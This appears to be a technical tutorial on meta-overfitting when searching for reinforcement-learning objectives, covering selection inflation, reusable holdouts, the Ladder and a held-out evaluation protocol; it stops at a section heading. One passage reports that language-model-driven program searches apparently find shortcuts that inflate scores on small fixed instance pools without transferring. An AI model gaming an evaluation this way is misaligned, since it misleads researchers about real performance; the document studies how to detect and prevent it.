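# Testing whether discovered training objectives generalise: held-out evaluation and meta-overfitting

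## What a discovered objective is and how it can be overfit

A discovered objective is a loss, reward function or update rule found by automated search. Researchers previously derived these by hand. Most work on discovered objectives is in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from the consequences of its actions. The search keeps whatever scores best under the conditions it was run in, but the designer usually wants an objective that also works under other conditions.

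At each step, a reinforcement learning agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The reward function determines the reward for each situation. A policy assigns probabilities to the possible actions in each state. The return is the total reward over time, usually discounted as $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count less. In the standard formulation, which Korkmaz (2024) sets out in *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the agent's task is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

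An agent needs a loss because a return alone doesn't specify how to change the weights of a neural network. The loss is a function of the weights and recent experience, and training lowers it in small steps. The update rule is the whole procedure that turns experience into new weights. It consists of the loss and any running estimates or auxiliary networks the loss relies on.

### Two nested loops

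Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used hand-designed algorithm, contains a "drift" term that penalises a new policy for moving too far from the old one. Learned Policy Optimisation (LPO) replaces that term with a small neural network. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses LPO as one of its test cases. The network starts close to PPO's term. The search adds random noise to the network's weights to make a set of variants, each of which defines a slightly different policy loss. An agent then trains from scratch with each loss, for example on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and the return it earns at the end of training is that loss's score. The search moves the network's weights towards the variants that scored well, then repeats the process.

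One complete training run with a fixed objective is an inner loop. The agent inside it, including its architecture, algorithm and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), is the inner learner, and the number of updates or environment steps in the run is the training horizon. The outer search is the meta-loop, and the environments whose scores drive it are the meta-training environments. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, wrote the aim of the meta-loop as

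$$\eta^* = \arg\max_{\eta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{E}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta_0}\,[G],$$

where $\eta$ stands for the parameters of the update rule, $\mathcal{E}$ for an environment, $\theta_0$ for the agent's initial weights and $G$ for the expected return of the agent after its last update. Their rule, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), came from toy grid worlds and short decision chains, and they then used it to train agents on Atari games. Even here the search did not climb exactly the quantity in the formula. Memory limits forced Oh and colleagues to compute the gradient over a sliding window of updates, shorter than the agent's full lifetime.

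A language model can replace the random noise. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus write and recombine update rules as code. Each candidate trained agents in five environments with five random seeds per environment, so scoring one candidate took 25 inner-loop training runs. A search had ten generations with at least 24 new candidates in each, for a total of at least 240 candidates and 6,000 training runs. One generation took about 30 hours on four A100 GPUs. They ran four searches, so the candidate count, which is the number of objectives scored across all runs before the reported one was chosen, was at least 960.

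Sygkounas and colleagues also score rules differently from LPO. They took the highest return that an agent reached at any evaluation during training, rescaled it with reference bounds for each environment and averaged the results over the five environments. A rule whose agents peak early and then collapse can therefore score as well as one whose agents stay at their peak, although anyone who plans to use the agent from the end of training would want the second rule.

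### The optimal reward problem

If the designer already has a measure of success, why train the agent on anything else? Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave the classic answer for reward functions. They kept apart two things that reinforcement learning normally merges: a fitness function $F$, which scores the agent's whole history by what the designer (or evolution) cares about, and a reward function $r$, from which the agent learns. The optimal reward for a learner $A$ is then the one with the highest expected fitness over a distribution $P$ of environments. In the notation of a follow-up article by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*,

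$$r^*_A = \arg\max_{r \in R_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r), E\rangle}\,[F(h)].$$

Here $R_A$ is the set of rewards under consideration, and $h$ is the history produced when learner $A$ acts in environment $E$ using reward $r$. The optimal reward $r^*_A$ may change with the learner, as the subscript indicates, or with the distribution of environments, even if the designer's measure $F$ stays the same.

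The 2009 paper's first experiment put an agent in a 6 × 6 grid for 75,000 steps, with food in one corner and water in another. Each step on which the agent was not hungry added one to its fitness. Drinking added nothing, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and thirst returned at random after each drink. Singh, Lewis and Barto tried 3,240 reward functions. The best gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was hungry but not thirsty, so it penalised thirst even though the fitness function does not include thirst. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one also penalised thirst. Only a narrow range of thirst penalties was useful, and the best was 0.04, the difference between the two values above. Some reward functions kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time, but it then ate too seldom.

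In the follow-up article, a simulated bird hunts for worms at the ends of three corridors. Each time it eats one, another appears at random in one of the other two corridors, and the bird cannot see a worm until it stands on it. Its planning algorithm wrongly assumes that the current observation contains everything relevant, so it keeps predicting food where it found food before. When rewarded only for eating, the bird got stuck and ate an average of 1.09 worms in 10,000 steps, compared with 60.5 for purely random movement. The best reward combined a small weight on eating with a large bonus for actions the bird had not taken recently in its current situation, and it raised the average to 408.7. The bonus compensates for the algorithm's false assumption, so an agent that kept track of which corridors it had already checked would presumably need it much less.

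So a mismatch between a discovered objective and the designer's own measure is not evidence of a fault, and the only way to tell whether an objective is good is to train agents with it. Sorg (2011) shows in *The Optimal Reward Problem* that if the designer's own reward is among the candidates, the optimal reward does at least as well as that reward by the designer's measure. This guarantee applies to the true expectation in the formula above, which no search has access to.

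### Why the score is only a proxy

Let $F(\omega; E, A, T, s)$ be the performance, by the designer's measure, of learner $A$ after training with objective $\omega$ in environment $E$ for horizon $T$ with random seed $s$. The designer wants

$$J(\omega) = \mathbb{E}_{E,A,T,s}\,[F(\omega; E, A, T, s)]$$

to be large, where the expectation runs over everything for which the objective is meant. A typical search computes

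$$\hat{J}(\omega) = \frac{1}{NS}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{S} F(\omega; E_i, A_0, T_0, s_j),$$

with $N$ environments, $S$ seeds, one learner $A_0$ and one horizon $T_0$. More seeds bring the average closer to the expectation over seeds. More environments do the same for environments, provided they resemble a sample of the intended ones. Neither helps at all with $A$ and $T$, which the search holds at one value. The objective with the highest $\hat{J}$ can therefore do worse on $J$ than the designer's own reward, and choosing the top score out of many noisy ones inflates that score further.

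How good the approximation is depends on how broadly the objective is meant to apply. In one of Singh and colleagues' grid experiments, the distribution contains only six environments, one for each way to put two boxes in four corners, so a search can cover all of them. Five control tasks are a much worse approximation of reinforcement learning in general.

Meta-overfitting occurs when an objective's advantage is larger under the conditions in which it was discovered than under new conditions of the intended kind. Whether an objective has overfitted depends on where its designer means to use it, because specialisation can be a good aim. LPG, for example, outperformed a standard hand-designed algorithm on most of its own training environments, and Oh and colleagues remark that it may be the better choice for someone interested only in that class of problem. The designer should therefore state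 the intended use before testing. A related failure, a meta-level Goodhart effect, occurs when harder search on the measured score stops improving, or worsens, the performance the designer wanted.

### The meta-generalisation gap

To measure meta-overfitting, one needs environments that played no part in the search. Careful work uses separate meta-validation environments, for choosing among candidates and deciding when to stop, and meta-test environments, for a single estimate after every choice is final. One also needs a baseline, usually a well-tuned hand-designed objective. The meta-generalisation gap is the advantage over that baseline on the meta-training environments minus the same advantage on the meta-test environments:

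$$\text{gap} = (D_{\text{train}} - B_{\text{train}}) - (D_{\text{test}} - B_{\text{test}}),$$

where $D$ is the score of the discovered objective and $B$ that of the baseline. An invented example:

| | Meta-training | Meta-test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovered objective | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Tuned baseline | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Advantage | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.12 |

More than half of the discovered objective's 0.25 drop is not specific to it, because the baseline also lost 0.13 on the meta-test environments. This suggests that the new environments are harder or that their scores run lower. The remaining 0.12 turns the discovered objective's lead of 0.10 into a deficit of 0.02, so the baseline would do slightly better there.

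The gap means little without the two advantages it is calculated from. An objective that leads the baseline by 0.01 on both the meta-training and meta-test environments has a gap of zero but is hardly worth adopting, while one whose lead shrinks from 0.20 to 0.10 has a gap of 0.10 and is still the better choice. The gap also depends on how the baseline is tuned. If the baseline's settings suited only the meta-training environments, and retuning would raise its meta-test score from 0.57 to 0.60, the gap after retuning would be 0.15.

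Returns in different environments come in different units, and the same training runs can also give different gaps depending on how those returns are rescaled. Sygkounas and colleagues use fixed bounds, whereas Goldie and colleagues divide each environment's returns by the mean return of one of the competing methods in that environment.

### Environments, learner, horizon and seeds

The formula for $\hat{J}$ has four arguments besides the objective, and a search can overfit to any of them.

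A discovered objective can overfit to whatever stays constant across the meta-training environments. In the experiment with two boxes, food is available only at the moment a box opens, and an open box closes with probability 0.1 per step. Singh and colleagues chose that number so that running back and forth between the boxes would work better than waiting at one, and the best reward produces agents that run back and forth. Results from those six environments can't show how well the reward works if boxes close faster. Goldie and colleagues saw a related pattern with LPO. Losses that a language model proposed, all of them close to PPO, did worse than the evolved network on the meta-training environments but best of all methods on new ones.

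Sorg's Fish-or-Bait experiment shows that the best reward depends on both the learner and the horizon. An agent in a grid can eat worms, worth 0.04 each to the designer, or learn the longer routine of carrying a worm to the pond and eating a fish, worth 1.0. Sorg searched for the best reward separately at each horizon from 1,000 to 50,000 steps. At horizons between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward strongly favoured eating worms and heavily penalised eating fish, because an agent that learned to fish would have too little time left to benefit from it. From 26,000 steps, the best reward penalised worms and rewarded fish. A reward chosen at 25,000 steps would therefore steer agents trained for twice as long away from the better food. The horizon at which fishing became worthwhile also depended on the learner. Agents that took random actions more often needed a longer horizon, since a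 random action could make them eat the worm on the way to the pond.

Random seeds affect both the inner loops and the search itself. An objective may score well because of a few lucky initialisations in the inner loops, and retraining with fresh seeds reveals this with little compute. The search can also produce different results from run to run, and the two GPT-5.2 searches of Sygkounas and colleagues ended with two distinct algorithms. Goldie and colleagues evaluated their learned algorithms over 16 seeds, but meta-learned each algorithm with a single seed because of the compute required. They describe this as standard procedure in the literature. Their confidence intervals therefore describe how much agents vary under one discovered algorithm, and it is unknown how much the algorithm itself would vary if the search ran again.

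### Overfitting a policy and overfitting a rule

Overfitting in reinforcement learning normally refers to policies. For example, an agent trains in some mazes and then fails in one it has not seen. The usual test, as Korkmaz defines it, runs a trained policy, with its weights fixed, in an environment whose states, dynamics or other parts have been altered.

A training rule has to be tested differently from a trained agent. Korkmaz treats a training algorithm as a function from environments to policies, so testing the rule means using it to train a fresh agent in a new environment and measuring that agent there. An agent trained in ten mazes may fail in an eleventh even though the same rule could easily train a new agent there. Meta-overfitting is the opposite case, in which agents cope well with small changes to the environments used to discover the rule, but the rule teaches a fresh agent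 nothing in an unfamiliar one.

RL², an early meta-learning method, runs a recurrent network across the agent's entire lifetime, and learning happens through changes in the network's internal state. Oh and colleagues point out that such methods do not clearly separate agent from algorithm, so what they learn is specific to one agent architecture. *Improving Generalization in Meta Reinforcement Learning using Learned Objectives* (2019) introduced MetaGenRL, which learns a separate objective, and reported that it could train randomly initialised agents in "entirely different" environments without the overfitting seen in RL². However, a comparison by Oh and colleagues a year later described MetaGenRL's transfer as being between tasks in the same physics simulator, MuJoCo. LPG transferred much further, from toy problems to Atari, but *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with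 Adversarial Environment Design* (Jackson, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) still found a generalisation gap when such rules met unseen environments, and attributed part of it to the choice of meta-training environments.

Testing a rule also takes far more compute than testing a trained policy, because each new data point requires a complete training run rather than one episode in a new environment. Meta-test sets therefore tend to be small and estimates of the gap noisy.

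## Theory: how selection inflates the winner's score

A search can appear to find an improvement even when every objective it tried is equally good. Suppose a meta-loop scores $C$ candidates with the same true performance $J$, and each measured score equals $J$ plus a random error with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each score is an unbiased estimate of $J$, but the search keeps the highest-scoring candidate, whose score probably had a large positive error.

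### The best of many equal candidates

If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected inflation depends only on $C$ and $\sigma$. Let $F(v)$ be the probability that one error, measured in units of $\sigma$, falls below $v$, and let $f$ be the corresponding density. All $C$ errors fall below $v$ with probability $F(v)^C$, so the largest error has the expected value

$$e_C = \int v\, C\, F(v)^{C-1} f(v)\, dv.$$

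On average, the winner's score exceeds its true performance by $\sigma e_C$.

| Candidates $C$ | 2 | 3 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $e_C$ | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

A single error exceeds two standard deviations about 2.3% of the time, while the largest of 100 errors does so about 90% of the time. The inflation grows slowly as candidates are added, so a search with ten candidates already has almost half the inflation of a search with 1,000.

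Smith and Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 article on decision analysis. It needs neither normal errors nor equal candidates, as a short proof by Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, shows. Let $V_i$ be the measured score of candidate $i$ and $\mu_i$ its true performance. Let $w$ be the candidate with the highest score and $b$ the one that is truly best. Then

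$$V_w - \mu_w \;\ge\; V_w - \mu_b \;\ge\; V_b - \mu_b.$$

The left inequality holds because $\mu_b$ is the highest true performance, and the right one because $V_w$ is the highest score. The last expression averages zero because the identity of $b$ doesn't depend on the errors. The winner's error therefore averages zero or more.

Picking the top score may still be the right decision, but *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, explains that the score overestimates what the decision is worth. The post is mainly about making a separate choice in each of many situations and then averaging the estimated values of the chosen options. Adding more situations does not remove the bias, because every term in the average is already biased upward. Sygkounas and colleagues' scoring has this structure, since it averages the agents' peak returns. If an agent's true performance stayed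 constant over ten evaluations with independent errors, its peak would exceed that performance by 1.54 standard deviations of a single evaluation on average, and including more environments and seeds would not reduce this excess. Rules whose agents fluctuate more would gain more from it.

The number of attempts also matters when researchers compare search methods. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three language-model evolutionary searches 40 times each on five optimisation tasks. From the 40 results, they computed the exact average best score across all subsets of a given size. On Cloudcast, a broadcast-planning task, the method EvoX ranked last with one run and first with 40. Cloudcast scores are deterministic, so this change came from real differences between runs rather than measurement error. In a search for training objectives, the best score can rise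 because the search found a better objective or because of a lucky measurement error, and researchers can't tell which from the score alone.

### Environments and seeds

To see where $\sigma$ comes from, write the result of candidate $i$ in environment $j$ with seed $k$ as

$$Y_{ijk} = \mu_i + a_j + b_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ijk}.$$

The term $a_j$ is the amount by which environment $j$ is easier or harder for every candidate. It cannot change which candidate wins, and it cancels in a comparison with a baseline trained in the same environments. The term $b_{ij}$ is how much better or worse candidate $i$ does in environment $j$ than its average would suggest, and $\varepsilon_{ijk}$ is the luck of one training run. With $m$ environments and $s$ seeds in each, the variance of a candidate's average score around its true performance, leaving out the shared $a_j$, is

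$$\sigma^2 = \frac{s_{\text{env}}^2}{m} + \frac{s_{\text{seed}}^2}{m\,s},$$

where $s_{\text{env}}$ and $s_{\text{seed}}$ are the standard deviations of $b_{ij}$ and $\varepsilon_{ijk}$. An invented example sets both to 0.10 and has 100 independent, equally good candidates:

| Environments | Seeds in each | Training runs per candidate | $\sigma$ | Expected inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 0.056 | 0.140 |
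| 4 | 64 | 256 | 0.050 | 0.126 |
| 16 | 4 | 64 | 0.028 | 0.070 |
| 16 | 1 | 16 | 0.035 | 0.089 |

If all 100 candidates were exactly as good as a hand-designed baseline, the winner of the search with four environments and four seeds would still appear to beat the baseline by 0.14 on average. One search by Sygkounas and colleagues used at least 240 candidates, five environments and five seeds. If its candidates were independent, its inflation under these invented deviations would be about the same.

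Using sixteen times as many seeds reduces the inflation only from 0.140 to 0.126, and infinitely many would still leave 0.125. A new seed in the same environment changes $\varepsilon_{ijk}$ but not $b_{ij}$. With 64 seeds, the search measures a candidate's performance in those four environments very precisely, but that performance still includes any accidental fit to them.

For a fixed number of training runs $ms$, the seed term stays the same however the runs are divided, so using more environments always lowers the predicted inflation. One seed in each of 16 environments takes as many runs as four seeds in each of four, and reduces the inflation from 0.140 to 0.089. But a single seed per environment gives no way to separate seed luck from environment fit. The formula also assumes that the environments are independent draws from the intended range, so 16 variants of one maze would count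 for little more than one environment.

Retraining the winner with fresh seeds in the same environments removes only the part of its inflation that came from lucky seeds. On average, the inflation divides in proportion to the same two variances. With four environments and four seeds, the environment term accounts for 80% of the variance, so about 0.112 of the inflation comes from fit to the environments and 0.028 from lucky seeds. Retraining would therefore lower the score by only 0.028 on average, which would look like a successful replication even though the whole lead is spurious.

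### Real differences and related candidates

Equally good candidates are the worst case for a given number of candidates and amount of noise. Smith and Winkler also simulated three candidates with true values $-\Delta$, 0 and $\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is in units of the noise. The 2006 article understated the inflation because of an error in the simulation, and Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: “The Optimizer’s Curse”*, published the right values:

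| Separation $\Delta$ | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected inflation | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Probability of choosing the best | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The original value at a separation of 1.0 was 0.22, less than half the corrected value. Real differences reduce the inflation, but the inflation becomes small only when they are about twice as large as the noise.

With many candidates, one can treat their true performances as normally distributed too, with standard deviation $\tau$. The winner's measured lead over the average candidate is then $e_C\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$, and on average a fraction $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ of it is real. For $\tau = 0.05$ and 100 candidates, four environments with four seeds give a measured lead of 0.188, of which 0.084 is real. Sixteen environments with four seeds give a measured lead of only 0.144, but 0.109 of it is real,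 so the winning objective is better on average even though its measured score is lower.

This fraction can also be used to correct the winner's score. Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior expectation, which in the model above means multiplying the winner's lead by $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probability distributions would come from. Researchers can partly estimate them from a search log, because the variance of all the scores estimates $\tau^2+\sigma^2$, and repeated runs estimate the noise. This requires that they kept the losing candidates' scores and that the candidates come from one fixed population, which is not true of an evolutionary search because its population changes in every generation.

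Errors may also be positively correlated, which reduces the inflation. Smith and Winkler give the example of two equally good options, each equally likely to look too good or too bad by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one option looks too good 75% of the time. If the errors are identical, this happens 50% of the time, the same as for a single option, so choosing between them adds no bias. More generally, when every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the inflation is $\sigma e_C\sqrt{1-\rho}$. A correlation of 0.9 would reduce the 0.140 above to 0.044.

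Variants of one parent, such as the noisy copies of a network in the search behind LPO, probably have strongly correlated errors. Within one generation, this correlation reduces the inflation of the winner's score. Over several generations the reduction is smaller, because the search may have chosen the parent for its accidental fit to the environments, and the offspring inherit some of that fit. The formula for the best of $C$ independent draws does not describe such a search.

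### When proposals depend on earlier scores

Suppose first that someone fixes a list of $C$ candidates before scoring any of them on $N$ evaluation instances. For a discovered objective, an instance might be one environment with one seed. If scores lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded numbers strays from its expectation, gives

$$P(\text{some score is wrong by more than } \varepsilon) \le 2C\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 N}.$$

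The largest error is therefore of order $\sqrt{\log C/N}$, which grows slowly with $C$. In a meta-loop, however, the inequality no longer applies, because the candidates depend on earlier scores, which depend on the instances.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show that the inflation can be much worse by describing an attack on machine-learning competitions, where participants submit predicted labels for a hidden test set and see their error rate on a public leaderboard. The attacker submits $C$ random lists of 0s and 1s, keeps those with an error rate of at most one half, and takes a majority vote on each label. Each surviving list agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small agreements. The combined list beats chance on the leaderboard by order $\sqrt{C/N}$, but does no better than chance on other labels. With 400 submissions and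 4,000 labels, and ignoring constants, $\sqrt{\log C/N}$ is about 0.04 and $\sqrt{C/N}$ is about 0.32. An evolutionary search that recombines its earlier winners does something similar, though it isn't designed to exploit the test set.

Large errors can occur even without an attacker. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 holdout examples (examples set aside for checking) and 10,000 variables, all pure noise. The analyst kept the variables whose correlation with the label was large enough in both sets and had the same sign, then built a classifier from the 500 strongest. The classifier's accuracy was over 63% on the holdout set, although its true accuracy was 50%.

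### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm, Thresholdout, that stands between the analyst and the holdout set. The analyst has free access to the training set and asks about functions with values between 0 and 1, such as whether a classifier labels an example correctly. For each function, the algorithm does the following:

1. It computes the function's average on the training set and on the holdout set.
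2. It compares the difference between the two averages with a threshold, for instance 0.04, after adding random noise.
3. If the difference is below the noisy threshold, it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
4. If the difference is above it, the algorithm returns the holdout average with more noise, reduces an "overfitting budget" by one and draws new noise for the threshold.
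5. Once the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The noise gives the answers a property called differential privacy, which means that changing any single holdout example barely changes the probability of any answer. The analyst therefore can't learn enough about individual examples to fit them, whatever strategy they use. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided the budget grows more slowly than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes an alternative, describes this quadratic limit on "bad" hypotheses as a restriction of the method.

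When Dwork and colleagues repeated the noise experiment with Thresholdout, the classifier no longer overfitted the holdout set. In a second simulation they made 20 of the variables weakly informative, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

A search for training objectives could hardly use the guarantee directly. For 100 questions, a tolerance of 0.1, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the theorem requires about 1.4 million holdout instances. Dwork and colleagues did not intend these constants for practical use, and their own experiment used weaker settings than the proof requires. But even 10,000 instances are too many when each one requires a complete training run. The search can still use the underlying principle that a holdout set stays useful for longer if the search receives less information from it.

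### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's Ladder applies this principle to a leaderboard. It computes each submission's error rate on the hidden labels. If that rate is lower than the best published so far by more than a margin $\eta$, the Ladder publishes it, rounded to a multiple of $\eta$. Otherwise it repeats the old value, and the participant learns only that the submission was not a clear improvement.

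The proof counts possible histories. Error rates lie between 0 and 1, so the published value can improve at most about $1/\eta$ times, and a short string of bits suffices to record when it improved and to what value. If that string has $B$ bits, the participant can have seen at most $2^B$ different histories. For any one history, the next submission doesn't depend on the hidden labels, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it, and one can add up the failure probabilities over all histories. A small margin allows more histories, while a large one makes the published value coarser. The best compromise gives an error of order

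$$\left(\frac{\log(CN)}{N}\right)^{1/3}.$$

Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can do better than order $\sqrt{\log C/N}$. The Ladder does not match this bound, so a better method may exist. The Ladder's guarantee covers only the best published score, not the score of every submission.

A version of the Ladder without a preset margin compares submissions example by example and publishes a new value only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference. Its justification is partly heuristic. In a test with 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality competition, it produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the test shows only that the Ladder does no harm there. The simulated attack is better evidence that it helps.

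A meta-loop could follow the same rule by keeping the current objective unless a challenger beats it by a clear margin on the meta-validation environments, and returning nothing else. The rule weakens if several searches share those environments. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a guarantee for participants with several accounts, but an error of $\varepsilon$ requires a number of examples proportional to the number of accounts and, up to logarithmic factors, to $1/\varepsilon^3$. Restarts of a search are like separate accounts if each keeps its own best score.

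### One bit per comparison

Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, applies this theory to program search. His model describes a search in which a language model proposes one new program at a time, and the program replaces the current one if it scores at least as well on a pool of $N$ instances. The only feedback is one bit per comparison. If the search receives $k$ bits in total and scores lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\beta$ no program's measured score exceeds its true score by more than

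$$r = \sqrt{\frac{(k+1)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}.$$

The proof again counts histories, and $k$ bits allow at most $2^k$ of them. With ten comparisons, three instances and 95% confidence, $r$ is 1.33, which is more than the range of scores, so the bound is useless. Reducing $r$ to 0.1 takes about 530 instances, or about 67,000 if the search instead receives three full-precision numbers per round, as in Gallego's experiments.

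The same formula requires about 33,000 instances, or 32 million training runs, for 960 comparisons, the number of candidates in Sygkounas and colleagues' four searches. Their searches used about 24,000 runs and gave much richer feedback. Limiting the number of replacements would lower the requirement, for the same reason that the Ladder works. A search that makes at most 100 comparisons and must stop after its fifth replacement has so few possible histories that about 1,060 instances would suffice instead of 3,650.

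An upper bound alone doesn't show that such inflation can happen. Gallego therefore constructs a search that produces it, using what he calls a richness assumption. It requires that programs can recognise which of $g$ equally likely groups an instance belongs to. It also requires that, for any choice of groups, there is a program that scores $\delta$ above a base level in some groups, $\delta$ below it in others and exactly at it in the rest. The search then works through the groups in pairs:

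1. It takes a program that does better in one group of the pair and worse in the other, and compares it with a program that always scores at the base level.
2. The answer reveals which of the two groups has more instances in the pool.
3. After all $g/2$ comparisons, it builds a program that favours the more numerous group of every pair.

The groups are equally likely in the long run, so the final program's gains and losses cancel and its true score equals the base level. Its score on the pool is higher by at least $\tfrac{\delta}{8}\sqrt{g/N}$ on average when $g \le N/4$. Since $k = g/2$, this inflation is of order $\sqrt{k/N}$, the same as in the upper bound. With 48 instances, 12 groups and the largest possible $\delta$, the average inflation after six comparisons is at least about 3 points on a 100-point scale. The inflation in Gallego's simulation was 14 points.

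The construction proves that a search can inflate its score this much, but it does not show that a typical search will. In Gallego's experiments, 16 of 53 apparent improvements failed to transfer, which suggests that language models find such shortcuts without being told to. The theorem does not strictly cover these experiments, because each task used three fixed configurations instead of a random sample. With such a small fixed pool, a program can specialise in every instance, and only the range of scores limits the inflation. The same applies when meta-training uses a handful of standard control tasks.

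Richness fails if candidates can't distinguish between instances. A loss function that receives only a few rescaled quantities at each update is presumably less able to distinguish them than free-form code that can read the number of actions or the size of the rewards. Richness also fails if a program can recognise instances only by naming them individually and each one is unlikely to come up. Gallego shows that if a program can name at most $L$ configurations and none has a probability above $p$, the average inflation is at most $2\delta L\sqrt{p/N}$. In his example, a cryptographic task has only a few standard moduli, so a program can contain a special case for each. The same task has around 100,000 possible input sizes, so special cases for individual sizes gain almost nothing.

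However, a large range of values doesn't protect against conditions that each cover many values. A program can't list every input size, but it can treat sizes above some cut-off differently, and a few cut-offs can divide even a continuous range into equally likely groups. In a simulation with 25,600 equally likely values, inflation was about 47 times as large when the search grouped values this way as when it named them individually. A training rule could group reward scales or episode lengths in the same way.

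### Other learners and other kinds of task

All these results compare a score on some instances with the expected score on new instances from the same distribution. Dwork and colleagues, Blum and Hardt, and Gallego prove their main bounds for independent draws. For a discovered objective, these results cover new seeds and new environments of the kind the search already used, with the same learner and training horizon.

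Changing the learner or the horizon adds an error that none of the formulas include. In Sorg's Fish-or-Bait experiment, even perfect measurement at 25,000 steps, with no selection inflation, would have led to the wrong reward for agents that train for 50,000 steps. Likewise, an objective could pass a Thresholdout check on a thousand new mazes and fail on a robot.

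## How to separate discovery from evaluation

No formula corrects for conditions that a search never sampled, so the designer has to hold back some environments and test the finished objective on them. Researchers who tune algorithms by hand face the same problem. In *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning*, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2009) warned that a method tuned on a few benchmarks may fail on similar problems. Their extreme example was a "learning algorithm" for Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. The algorithm follows the best policy, which researchers already know, from the first episode and never changes, so it would beat every algorithm that actually learns.

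In *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2011) explain why reinforcement learning is especially prone to what they call "environment overfitting". In supervised learning, the designer has a limited set of examples and remains unsure what distribution they came from. A simulator provides unlimited data, so the designer can keep trying settings until little about the environment is uncertain by the time the test begins. Whiteson and colleagues recommend testing on many environments drawn from a stated target distribution. They call specialising in that distribution "fitting", which is desirable, and reserve "overfitting" for specialising in the evaluation at the expense of the target distribution.

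Whiteson and colleagues tested this on tile coding, which divides the range of each state variable into cells and learns a value for each cell. One version had fixed cells, and another adapted them to the range of values it had seen so far. They created a distribution of environments by adding noise to Mountain Car and two other standard problems, distorting the observations and varying the starting states. For each problem and version, they ran 3,024 configurations in 25 tuning environments, kept the best one and ran it in 100 new environments. The adaptive version beat the fixed one and roughly matched a third version that knew the correct range in advance. With a single environment, the designer could have looked up the range, so adapting to it would have brought no benefit. They acknowledge that they designed the distribution to favour adaptation.

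### The protocol

A meta-loop automates this kind of tuning, so the same remedy applies. The protocol below uses three sets of environments instead of two, because the search and the choice of a final candidate can each overfit.

1. State the intended range of use, meaning the environments, learners and training horizons for which the objective is meant. Otherwise, a designer who sees a bad result on a robot can decide afterwards that the objective was only ever for games.

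2. Assign environments to meta-training, meta-validation and meta-test by family. A family here is a group of environments with a common simulator, reward scheme or observation format. If the designer splits by level or seed, the same family ends up on both sides, and an objective that depends on that family's reward scale will pass the test. Moving an environment to another set after seeing its scores also breaks this step.

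3. Search, using only the meta-training environments. This keeps the meta-test environments from influencing which objectives the search proposes. A common way to break the rule is to plot meta-test returns during the search, supposedly just for monitoring, and then to restart the search when the curve looks bad.

4. Choose one candidate on the meta-validation environments. This filters out candidates that lead on meta-training only because they happen to fit those environments. The winner's meta-validation score is the highest of several and therefore inflated, so it can't serve as the final estimate. Taking three candidates to the meta-test and reporting the best one brings the same inflation into the final result.

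5. Freeze the code, the hyperparameters and the tuning rule. The tuning rule says how a user may adapt the learner to a new environment, for example by trying three learning rates with two seeds each and then retraining with the best rate and fresh seeds. It has to cover the baseline too. The designer breaks this step by trying several learning rates on the meta-test environments without such a rule and reporting the runs with the highest return.

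6. Run the meta-test once. "Once" refers to one planned batch of runs, which can include many environments and seeds. It prevents the designer from repeating the test until the result looks good. Adding seeds until a difference becomes significant breaks the rule, as does dropping an environment because the new objective failed there.

A long search usually saves many checkpoints of its objective, and designers can easily make the mistake of choosing the one with the highest meta-test return. That return is inflated because it was selected for being the highest, so the designer should use meta-validation scores for this choice too.

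If a test environment crashes because of a fault in the simulator, the designer can repair the simulator and rerun the frozen objective, provided the report mentions this. But if the designer repairs the objective after seeing a poor result, the meta-test environments become meta-validation environments, and a clean estimate requires new ones.

### How DiscoGen hides the test

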